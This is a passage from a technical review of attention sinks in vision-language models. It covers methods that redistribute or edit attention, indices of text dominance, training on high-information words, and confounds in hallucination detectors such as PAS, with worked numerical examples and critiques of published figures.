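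If attention to sinks contributes almost nothing, moving it to the rest of the image might improve the model's performance. Kang and colleagues tried this without retraining. For each text token, they select the heads that already attend to image content. A head qualifies if it gives the image at least 0.2 of its attention and if a large enough share of that (80% for general questions) goes to image tokens that are not sinks. In these heads, they take 60% of the attention from all sinks, including those in the text, and divide it among the remaining image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

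Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the text-sink, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.35 to other image tokens and 0.10 to other text. The other image tokens hold 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, of the image's attention, so the head qualifies. The sinks hold 0.55 in total, and redistributing 0.6 of that moves 0.33 to the other image tokens, raising their share from 0.35 to 0.68. Of this increase, 0.30 comes from the text-sink and only 0.03 from the visual sinks.

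All six models that Kang and colleagues tested improved on every benchmark, though often by less than a point. The table shows two of them. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMVP contains pairs of pictures that CLIP does not distinguish well.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 78.5 → 78.6 | 82.5 → 82.8 |
| GQA | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 |
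| VizWiz | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.6 | 84.3 → 84.9 |
| POPE (accuracy) | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
| MMVP | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 |

Kang and colleagues chose the method's settings using a tenth of the test questions from some of these benchmarks, which may favour the method slightly. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers for invented content, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 2.41 to 4.09, which is hard to reconcile with the small drop in the share of answers with invented content, from 44.1% to 43.5%.

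Selecting the heads was essential. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores on all three benchmarks tested fell to 0.0 because the model could no longer produce answers. Some heads therefore need their attention to sinks. Many heads probably attend to a sink when they have nothing to add, and redistribution makes them add image content that later layers do not normally receive.

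### A visual sink's key points the same way as the text-sink's

Attention depends on how well a query matches a key, so large entries in a token's vector don't by themselves explain why other tokens attend to it. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared the keys in ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. They used V* Bench, whose questions concern small details in large photographs. The benchmark supplies a box around the object in question, and the box covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens.

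Zhang and colleagues define a visual sink by attention alone, as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times the average attention of an image token. Qwen3-VL represents a V* picture with about 3,300 tokens, so a sink there receives at least 3% of the attention that goes to the image. The text-sink is the text token that receives the most attention from the question. In most of these models it is the first token of the sequence, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it receives 74% of the question's attention.

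Seven of the ten models had strong visual sinks. In the layer with the strongest effect, one to five sinks per image held between 24% and 81% of the image's attention. The sinks hardly depended on the question, since replacing it with a generic prompt left most of the sinks in the later layers unchanged.

The language model seems to determine whether strong sinks occur. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder, but sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in the first, which uses the language model Qwen2.5, and 24% in the second, which uses Qwen3. The two may also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. Size matters too, since sinks received 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 12% in Qwen3-VL-2B.

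To compare keys, Zhang and colleagues use the centred cosine similarity. With $k_j$ as the key of an image token, $k_t$ as the key of the text-sink and $\bar k$ as the average key of all image tokens, it is

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\;\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two keys differ from the average image key in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues compute this value for each head that has its own keys, then average over those heads.

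Take keys with just two entries. Let the average image key be (1, 0) and the text-sink's key (1, 4), and consider patch A with key (1.1, 2) and patch B with key (3, 0.1). Subtracting the average gives (0, 4) for the text-sink, (0.1, 2) for A and (2, 0.1) for B. The centred cosines are

$$\tilde c_A=\frac{0\times0.1+4\times2}{4\times2.0025}\approx0.999,\qquad \tilde c_B=\frac{0\times2+4\times0.1}{4\times2.0025}\approx0.05 .$$

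Patch A is aligned with the text-sink and patch B is not. Without centring, the cosines would be 0.97 for A and 0.27 for B. B's 0.27 comes mostly from the first entry, which doesn't distinguish sinks from other patches because all the image keys share it to some degree.

The alignment matters because most queries match the text-sink's key well. If we leave out the division by $\sqrt d$, a query of (0, 2) gives patch A a score of 4 and patch B a score of 0.2. After the exponential, A gets about 45 times as much attention as B, even though A's key is shorter.

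### Comparing six detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested how well six features separate sinks from other image tokens. The table gives each feature's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sink above a random non-sink image token. A useless feature would score 50%. The averages and minimums are over the seven models with strong sinks.

| Feature of the image token | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
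|---|---|---|
| Long vector | 80.1% | 25.0% |
| Short value vector | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Short key | 77.4% | 49.0% |
| Score that varies little between question tokens | 78.4% | 65.0% |
| Cosine with the text-sink's key | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Centred cosine with the text-sink's key | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Vector length and value length identify sinks well in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, but not reliably in Gemma-4. Only the centred cosine reached 99% in every model. Even this measure can mistake other tokens for sinks, because sinks are so rare. When Zhang and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as there were sinks in the image, 99% of them were sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 7% in Gemma-4-E2B.

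Kang and colleagues' detector measures how concentrated a vector is in its sink dimensions rather than how long it is, and none of the six features matches it exactly. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested that detector on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, sound and text. At the threshold of 20, it flagged most tokens in the deeper layers, including the patches showing a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. In this model, many ordinary tokens also have large entries in the sink dimensions.

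### Changing the keys

The resemblance between a sink's key and the text-sink's key might not be what draws the attention, so Zhang and colleagues changed the keys in four of the models, using 20 pictures. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B with the strongest sinks, removing the part of each sink's key that lies along the text-sink's key cut the sinks' share of the image's attention from 68% to 0%, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text-sink's key raised their share from 0% to 97%, compared with 4% when they received a random key of the same length.

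In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found the same in four other models. They copied the sink's key to another token in the prompt while blocking attention to the original sink. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention to the receiving token rose from about 0.02% to 3–5%. Copying the sink's value instead had almost no effect.

For use on whole benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues apply a gentler edit in every layer. They select the image tokens whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5, unless these make up more than 2% of the image, in which case they leave the layer alone. With $\hat u$ as the text-sink's key scaled to length 1, the edit is

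$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\big(k_j\cdot\hat u-\mathrm{median}_n(k_n\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u ,$$

where the median is over all image tokens. The selected token ends up with a typical amount of the text-sink's direction, while the rest of its key, its query and its value stay as they were.

In the two-dimensional example, $\hat u$ is about (0.24, 0.97), and patch A's component along it is 2.21. If the median component is 0.24, the edit changes A's key from (1.1, 2) to about (0.62, 0.09). A's score for the query (0, 2) falls from 4 to 0.19, almost the same as B's.

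In Pixtral, image keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so setting the image sink's component in that direction to zero still leaves it far above the others. This only halved the attention the sink received. Setting the component to the median removed that attention entirely.

The next table shows the four models' results on V* Bench. The brightest image token is the one that receives the most attention from the question. The text sink's share is its fraction of all the question's attention, including attention to text.

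| Model | Brightest image token in the box | Text-sink's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

The freed attention went back to the text-sink, as it had in the single *VisiPruner* example. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the sinks' attention "borrowed". The object in the box gained no attention, but it became the brightest part of the image because the sinks were no longer brighter.

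The models gave the same answer as before in 94% to 99% of cases. InternVL3.5's three-point loss amounts to about six of the 191 questions. The probabilities for the first word of the answer also barely changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.001 to 0.004.

The edit changed so little because it replaced one small value vector with a similar one. In these four models, a visual sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as that of a typical image token, and it points in much the same direction as the text sink's. In the layers with the strongest sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

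### Consequences for reading the map

The figures for the brightest token are averages over many layers, and choosing a good layer can also avoid the sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token in the best layer's unedited map was inside the box for 80% of the pictures. In later layers, where the sinks dominate, that share fell to zero. But finding the best layer requires pictures with known boxes, and in Pixtral the unedited map doesn't work at any layer.

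Deleting the brightest tokens from the finished map is simpler than editing keys, but it works less well. Zhang and colleagues removed every token above 100 times the average, without using the box to choose them. In the later half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, the brightest remaining token was then in the box 20% of the time, compared with 45% after editing keys. In InternVL3-8B, which has no strong sinks, deletion made the map worse because 85% of the removed tokens were in the box.

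A cleaner attention map helps software that uses it to crop images. Zhang and colleagues let models reason step by step. When a model became uncertain about its next word, they cropped the original picture to the region where the map was brightest and added the crop to the model's input. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the edited map. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the edited one. The model that wrote the answers ran without the edit, so the additional gain came from better crops.

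In Qwen3-VL-2B, however, the edit lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%, because in an early layer it created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times the average attention. Applying the edit only after the first quarter of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, close to the 66% the unedited model scored in a second run.

### Gemma-4, where the sinks affect the output

In most of Gemma-4's layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens, called a sliding window. With a full-size image in the prompt, the text-sink falls outside the question's window in these layers, and a few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention the image receives. In the remaining layers, where the question can attend to the whole prompt, no image token takes a large share.

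Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted into the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while the share going to the text before the image rose from zero to 37–49%. This supports the idea that the image tokens stand in for text that the question cannot attend to. But most of the attention to the earlier text was spread across it rather than going to the text-sink. The smaller image also contained less detail, which could also have affected the result.

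Unlike the sinks in the other models, those in Gemma-4 have values of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in the layers where they are strongest. Editing their keys changed the answers more often than in the other models (Gemma-4-E2B gave the same answer in 78% of cases) and did not clear the attention map. For Gemma-4-12B, the KL divergence was 0.53 on V* Bench but 0.002 on one set of larger pictures, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain the gap.

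These results show that Gemma-4 depends on the vectors of its sinks, but not that it gets any information about the picture from them. Swapping in vectors from a different picture, as in the experiment outlined for high-norm patches, would test whether it does.

### Why redistribution helped in one study and not in the other

Zhang and colleagues also tried redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, taking the attention from the visual sinks and spreading it over the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Attention to the object in the box rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL and two to three in InternVL3.5, but accuracy on V* Bench stayed the same in both models. Kang and colleagues had reported that a similar procedure improved results on every benchmark they tested.

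Kang and colleagues took attention from the text-sink as well as from image tokens, while Zhang and colleagues took it only from image tokens. In the worked example, the text-sink supplied 0.30 of the 0.33. The difference in sources alone can't explain the different results, because the object's attention more than doubled in Zhang and colleagues' study without any benefit.

The choice of heads may matter more. Kang and colleagues left out heads whose attention to the image went mainly to sinks. Zhang and colleagues tried all heads, and then only those that gave more than half of their attention to the image, which can select the heads with the strongest sinks. In their measurements, such heads seemed poor at finding objects. Heads that gave about 80% of their image attention to sinks gave the object only a tenth of the average attention per token, while heads with weaker sinks gave it 10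 to 30 times the average. Redistributing attention in proportion to existing weights in a head with strong sinks therefore mostly increases attention to irrelevant patches.

The models and tasks also differed. Kang and colleagues usually saw smaller gains in their newer models. On GQA, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 1.5 points and Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.2. Older models may have underused the image, leaving more room for improvement. Running Kang and colleagues' full procedure on Qwen3-VL with V* Bench, and the image-only version on LLaVA-1.5 with GQA, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from the model.

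There is another limit to redistribution, which applies to both studies. Within a head, it multiplies the weights of all ordinary image tokens by the same factor, so the object gains nothing relative to the other patches. *Beyond the Sink Token* describes a way to change those relative weights. Ordinary image and question tokens also have some component along the sink's key, positive or negative, and this affects how much attention they get. Zhu and colleagues shrink the component in all keys by a fraction $\beta$:

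$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\beta\,(k_j\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u .$$

They do this only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 in Gemma-3-4B. On five of the benchmarks, shrinking the component in all keys improved LLaVA-OneVision by 3.9 points, while editing only the sink's key improved it by 2.4.

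The amount of attention that moved to the image did not predict the gain in accuracy. Gemma-3-4B's image tokens gained more attention than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, but its accuracy improved less. Some of LLaVA-OneVision's gain might also come from finishing more of its answers rather than from using the image better, because the scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous responses as wrong. Without the edit, the model scored only 61.2% on POPE, where guessing between yes and no gives about 50%.

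### Models that take video and sound

Visual sinks also occur in models that process video with its soundtrack. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention from the last token, which the model uses to predict its answer, across the layers of the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni. Attention to the video faded over most of the network, then jumped at layer 31. A small set of image tokens, generally the first of a frame, caused the jump. These tokens peaked in the same dimensions (318, 1874 and 1819) as a sink in the opening instructions.

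By layer 31, the model no longer needed the sinks or the other video tokens to answer, so the jump probably doesn't mean that it uses the video again just before answering. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked the text from attending to any video or sound from that layer onwards, accuracy on a set of four-option questions about who speaks, and when, went from 42.24% to 42.52%.

Yoo and colleagues' results show that a sink can still be important to the model, and that how much a head attends to sinks is a poor guide to whether the model needs that head. They removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on questions about sights and sounds that may not be in a video. Two heads attended to sinks about equally strongly (0.76 and 0.78 on their measure), but removing one raised accuracy by 1.36 points, while removing the other lowered it by 3.91.

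In another test, Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the main sink's key to zero. This removed most of the attention to the sink, but it also lowered accuracy on a video benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, accuracy on a different benchmark fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. They argue that the sink's value acts as a shared bias, a nearly constant vector that the model adds to most tokens and that later layers rely on.

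This is compatible with the harmless edits in Qwen3-VL. When Zhang and colleagues suppressed the visual sinks, the text sink remained and took over the attention those sinks had received. Yoo and colleagues suppressed the main sink, which had no obvious substitute.

### Letting the first token attend to the prompt

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the picture or the question. Later tokens still give it most of their attention. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model processes the input, and leaves everything else unchanged. The token's vector then contains information about the input. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers could identify which of 500 inputs the vector came from up to 97% of the time.

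Later layers also gave the token less attention, although the edit did not target their weights. The drop was 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2 points in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. In each of four vision-language models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.29 to 1.36 points higher than with the best alternative method. The size of the drop in attention again did not predict the benefit, since Llama's average score on four text benchmarks was 3.6 points higher than with the best alternative.

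In Gemma-3, most of the attention that left the first token went to the image, while in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and the instructions. Weakening a sink therefore doesn't necessarily make a model attend more to the image, even when its answers improve.

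## Text tokens against image tokens

In many vision-language models, the average text token gets several times as much attention as the average image token. Researchers call this text dominance and often treat it as a sign that the model underuses the image.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured it in models for images, video, sound, time series and graphs (networks of linked items). For each output token, they averaged the attention weights over heads and a few layers, then rescaled them so that the weights on the input sum to 1. With $A_T$ and $A_O$ as the total attention to text tokens and to all other tokens, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ as the numbers of those tokens, their two indices are

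$$\mathrm{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|},\qquad \mathrm{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)} .$$

The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) divides the attention per text token by the attention per non-text token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. A value above 1 on either index means that attention favours text. The table gives averages for the last two layers of six models.

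| Model and input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Attention to other tokens | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 | 3,584 | 54.4% | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 117 | 576 | 28.4% | 15.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 50.9% | 157.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, speech | 71 | 80 | 49.3% | 1.2 |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 | 33 | 7.6% | 3.5 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 | 25 | 14.0% | 0.2 |

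In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MDI is 33.1 even though the image gets more than half of the attention. There are 30 image tokens for every text token, so an equal split of attention between text and image would give an MDI of 30. In the video model, an equal split would give 154. These large values mostly reflect how many tokens the encoder produces. In the graph model, by contrast, each graph token gets about five times as much attention as a text token, but the text as a whole gets 86% of the attention.

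Wu and colleagues report that text dominance typically grows with depth. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MDI rises from 2.3 in the first two layers to 21.1 in the middle and 33.1 at the end. In the 72B version, it peaks at 92.2 in the middle and ends at 24.5. For Kimi-VL-A3B, the main results list 28.39 in the last layers, but the per-token averages in the appendix give 2.8, so the decimal point in 28.39 is probably misplaced. Based on the appendix, text dominance in Kimi-VL shrinks with depth.

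### What a single sink does to the index

Suppose 600 image tokens receive 55% of the attention and 60 text tokens receive 45%. The index is

$$\frac{0.45/60}{0.55/600}\approx 8.2 .$$

If one text-sink holds 35 of the 45 points, the other 59 text tokens share 10%, and the index without the sink is

$$\frac{0.10/59}{0.55/600}\approx 1.8 .$$

Most of the apparent preference for text came from attention to a single token. A share this large is realistic, since the text sink in Qwen3-VL-8B received 74% of the question's attention. If the sink is the first token, which contains nothing about the input, attention to it does not show that the model relies on the question.

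In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the text and non-text shares add up to all the attention on the input, so any sink among the text tokens counts as text. The average shares for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Text receives 45.6% of the attention, and the index calculated from the averages is 25. (The published 33.1 is higher because Wu and colleagues average per-token weights over examples.) If a sink held 35 of those 45.6 percentage points, excluding it would lower the index to 6, so a sink could explain most of the index without eliminating text dominance. The sink would need to hold about 44 points to bring the remaining text tokens down to the level of the image tokens.

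None of the studies that compare text with images reports the index both with and without the text-sink. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each image token's share of the attention within the image, but this leaves out the comparison with text. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It adds up attention to the first token, the image, the instructions and the model's earlier output separately, but would still count a sink elsewhere in the instructions as part of the instructions. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) uses a per-token ratio to judge when a model is extracting information from the image during its reasoning, and averages over the text tokens in the context.

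### Repeating and removing tokens

Wu and colleagues suggest that text dominance comes largely from redundancy, because attention spreads thinly over many image tokens with overlapping content. To test this, they left the text unchanged and repeated the other tokens five or ten times. In the last layers, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and 8.70 respectively for speech, from 3.52 to 9.28 and 16.25 for time series, and from 0.20 to 0.69 and 1.35 for graphs. With ten repetitions, the graph model's attention went from favouring graph tokens to favouring text, although the repeated tokens added no new information.

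Dilution alone does not explain this. Within one head, the ratio between two tokens' attention weights depends only on their scores, so adding identical copies of a token lowers every weight by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The index can still rise because it averages weights over heads before dividing. Suppose head A gives a text token 0.9 and an audio token 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The index is 1. With ten copies of the audio token and the same scores, the text token gets 0.474 in head A and 0.011 in head B, while each audio copy gets 0.053 in head A and 0.099 in head B, so the index rises to 3.2.

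Some of the measured rise may come from this averaging. The rest would have to come from changed scores. This is plausible because the copies occupy new positions and the layers process them together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may disturb the position information. Computing the index for each head separately would show how much each effect contributes.

They also removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with pictures. Removing 90% of the tokens lowered the late-layer index from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether they chose the tokens at random or kept those that the vision encoder's class token attended to most. Accuracy went from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal, but to 33.7% with attention-based selection. The index was almost the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference in accuracy. On MMBench,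 where the model does much better, accuracy was 72.6% with a selected tenth of the tokens and 73.4% with all of them.

Another of their results suggests that the model attends least to images on the questions where images help accuracy most. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA's index. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest index and raised it from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest.

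This evidence is thin. The published accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per group. If so, the first gap is a difference of four questions and the second a difference of one. Question length could also produce the pattern. LLaVA always has 576 image tokens, so a shorter question gives a higher index for the same split of attention. A shorter question also gives fewer clues to someone who can't see the picture.

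### Rival causes and differences between models

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, propose a different cause. They argue that the early layers attend to the text because it still needs processing. Image tokens have already passed through a vision encoder and carry rich semantic information, while text tokens start as isolated word pieces.

They tested this on PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google, with 100 captioned images. For each image they took eight words from the caption, found the image token most similar to each, and replaced its vector with the word's. The replaced positions received more attention in early, middle and late layers. But density is not the only difference between a word's vector and an image token's, and the language model learned its keys and queries from words. Inserting text vectors from a later layer, which are also rich in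 context, would separate the effect of density from that of modality.

Wu and colleagues say graph tokens get high attention because they are dense, whereas Shanbhag and colleagues give density as the reason image tokens get little. Some of Shanbhag and colleagues' numbers also need checking. They report that the mean weight on an image token peaks at 0.0013, but PaliGemma has 1,024 image tokens, so the total would be 1.33, and attention weights can't sum to more than 1.

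Attention from text tokens differs between model families. In PaliGemma2-10B, it averaged 0.092 to each text token and 0.0003 to each image token. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it was higher to each image token (0.0032) than to each text token (0.0012).

Models also differ in when they attend to the image. According to *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B returns to the image in cycles, while LLaVA-1.5 settles on image regions early and spreads its attention late. That study describes PaliGemma-3B as integrating the image relatively early, whereas Shanbhag and colleagues place the integration in the last layers. Attention also depends on the word being generated. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that words for objects attend mainly to text in layers 3 to 19 and mainly to the image in layers 20 to 27, while other words hardly attend to the image after the first two layers.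 An index that averages over all output words and a few layers mixes these patterns.

A third explanation is training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can ignore the image and still come close to the lowest possible training loss. The extra loss equals the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the answer words in a training set follow from the text, and the other 5% are yes-or-no answers that are equally likely without the image and certain with it. Ignoring every image would then raise the average loss by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 per word, which would put little pressure on the model to use the images.

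### Does more attention to the image improve the answers?

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, changed the training data to counter this. Their measure, Visual Information Gain, compares how well a model predicts the answer $A$ to question $Q$ with and without the image $I$:

$$\mathrm{VIG}=\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(A\mid Q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(A\mid Q,I)} .$$

PPL is perplexity, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. The case without the image uses a blurred image instead. For a single word, the gain is the natural logarithm of its probability with the image divided by its probability without it, so a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a gain of ln 3, or about 1.1. In LLaVA's training data, "white" had a gain of 3.59, meaning the image made it about 36 times as probable. The gain for "of" was 0.01.

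Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain and computed the loss only on words in those examples whose gain was above the same threshold. The table compares the result with two methods that change attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B after training. PAI amplifies attention to the image, and VAR, the method of Kang and colleagues, redistributes attention.

| Test | Original | PAI | VAR | VIG training |
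|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-W, open questions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| MMVet, mixed skills | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| DocVQA, documents | 22.3 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Captions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 52.9% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| MMHal answers with invented content (lower is better) | 71.3% | 72.3% | 62.9% | 62.8% |

Amplifying attention greatly reduced invented objects in captions but slightly worsened the other four results. After VIG training, the model gave more attention to the image in every layer, especially the middle ones, and its answers improved on all five tests. It was also more accurate when the picture came with a misleading description. Training changed both attention and accuracy, so these results do not show that the extra attention caused the improvement. Forcing the retrained model's attention to the image back to its old level would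 test whether it did.

Selecting words seems to have mattered more than selecting examples. With example selection alone, the MMBench score was 57.6, well below the original model's 65.5. Adding word selection raised the score to 66.3. However, Lee and Hwang describe the version with only example selection as better than the original on all four benchmarks they compared.

Where attention goes within the image can matter even if the total stays the same. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models four worked examples of finding the odd one out by shape or colour, then a new picture. When they replaced the attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about the same as its 45.2% without examples. The 32B version fell from 78.5% to 52.2%, still above its 43.6% without examples. Gemma-3-27B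 fell to 0%, which suggests that it stopped producing usable answers, not just that it lost the benefit of the examples. If the replacement preserved the image's total attention, the MDI in the altered layers would not change.

### Attention to the model's own words

When a model describes a picture, it also attends to the words it has already written. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, use this as a warning of hallucination, meaning here the mention of an object that isn't in the picture. Their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) for the output token at position $k$ is

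$$s_{\mathrm{prel}}(k)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1}\alpha^{(h)}_{kj},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the first layer and $m$ is the number of input tokens. A high score means that much of the attention goes to earlier output.

Across three models and two sets of photographs, PAS had an average AUC of 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for SVAR, the closest competing score. SVAR comes from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which found that real objects draw more attention to the image than invented ones. Clark's June 2026 announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?*, lists medical imaging among the settings where PAS might eventually support reliability checks.

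Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also found that, in the first layer, attention to the model's earlier words had an average AUC of 84.8%, but attention to the instructions reached 84.7% and attention to the first token 83.5%. This raises a doubt, because the first token contains no evidence about the picture. All these attention sums tend to change as a caption gets longer, because there is more earlier output to attend to and the weights must still sum to 1.

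In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether PAS mainly detects how late a word comes, since invented objects are more common late in a caption. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, an object's position alone had an AUC of 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for PAS. Dividing the position by the caption's length raised its AUC to 84.6%. PAS kept a small lead in newer models, such as 77.1% against 73.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

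They then either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the text, or replaced them with generic text, which left it in about the same place. Comparing the two, they attributed about 98% of the drop in PAS and 93% of the drop in SVAR to position. Under one alternative prompt, detectors that depend on position fell to near chance. An error in the first sentence of a short medical report would be hard to detect with a position-dependent score.

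An object's position in the caption can reverse the comparison between real and invented objects' attention to the image. Suppose that early in a caption, real objects give the image 30% of their attention and invented ones 32%, and that later the figures are 10% and 12%. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the invented ones come late, the overall averages are 26% for real objects and 16% for invented ones. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in 5,000 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B. At most positions, invented objects gave the image at least as much attention as real ones. Much of the remaining gap disappeared when they compared only first mentions. *Same Attention, Different Truths* also found comparable attention for real and invented objects in the layers that attend most to the image.

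A similar problem affects the report in *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a sink. The paper defines sinks as a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and", rather than selecting tokens by measured attention. A caption might read, "There is a dog on the sofa, and a lamp stands beside it. A cup, a book and a pair of glasses are on the table." Of the five objects named after the first comma, four (lamp, cup, book and glasses) fall within five tokens after a listed token, even if all of them are in the picture. The 88.4% is therefore informative only when compared with the same share for correctly named objects, which Shukla and Kira don't give in their discussion of the figure.

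Adjusting attention at these marks did work better than adjusting it every ten tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of captions named an absent object with the first method and 39.4% with the second. But the caption above has six listed marks in 30 tokens, so the first method may have done better only because it adjusts attention more often. Making the same number of adjustments at random places would be a fairer comparison.

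### Taking the image away

A simpler test of whether a model relies on the image is to remove it. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, including medical images and video. They asked the usual questions but left out the image and didn't mention that it was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and they often described images that did not exist.

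This percentage doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the image and 60% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy, but only a third of its advantage over chance. When Asadi and colleagues later filtered the benchmarks, they counted how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. The table uses those counts and assumes four options per question in MMMU-Pro and five in MicroVQA, a test on microscope images.

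| Benchmark and model | Without image | With image | Accuracy kept | Advantage over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

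On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. Still, all three models scored far above chance without images.

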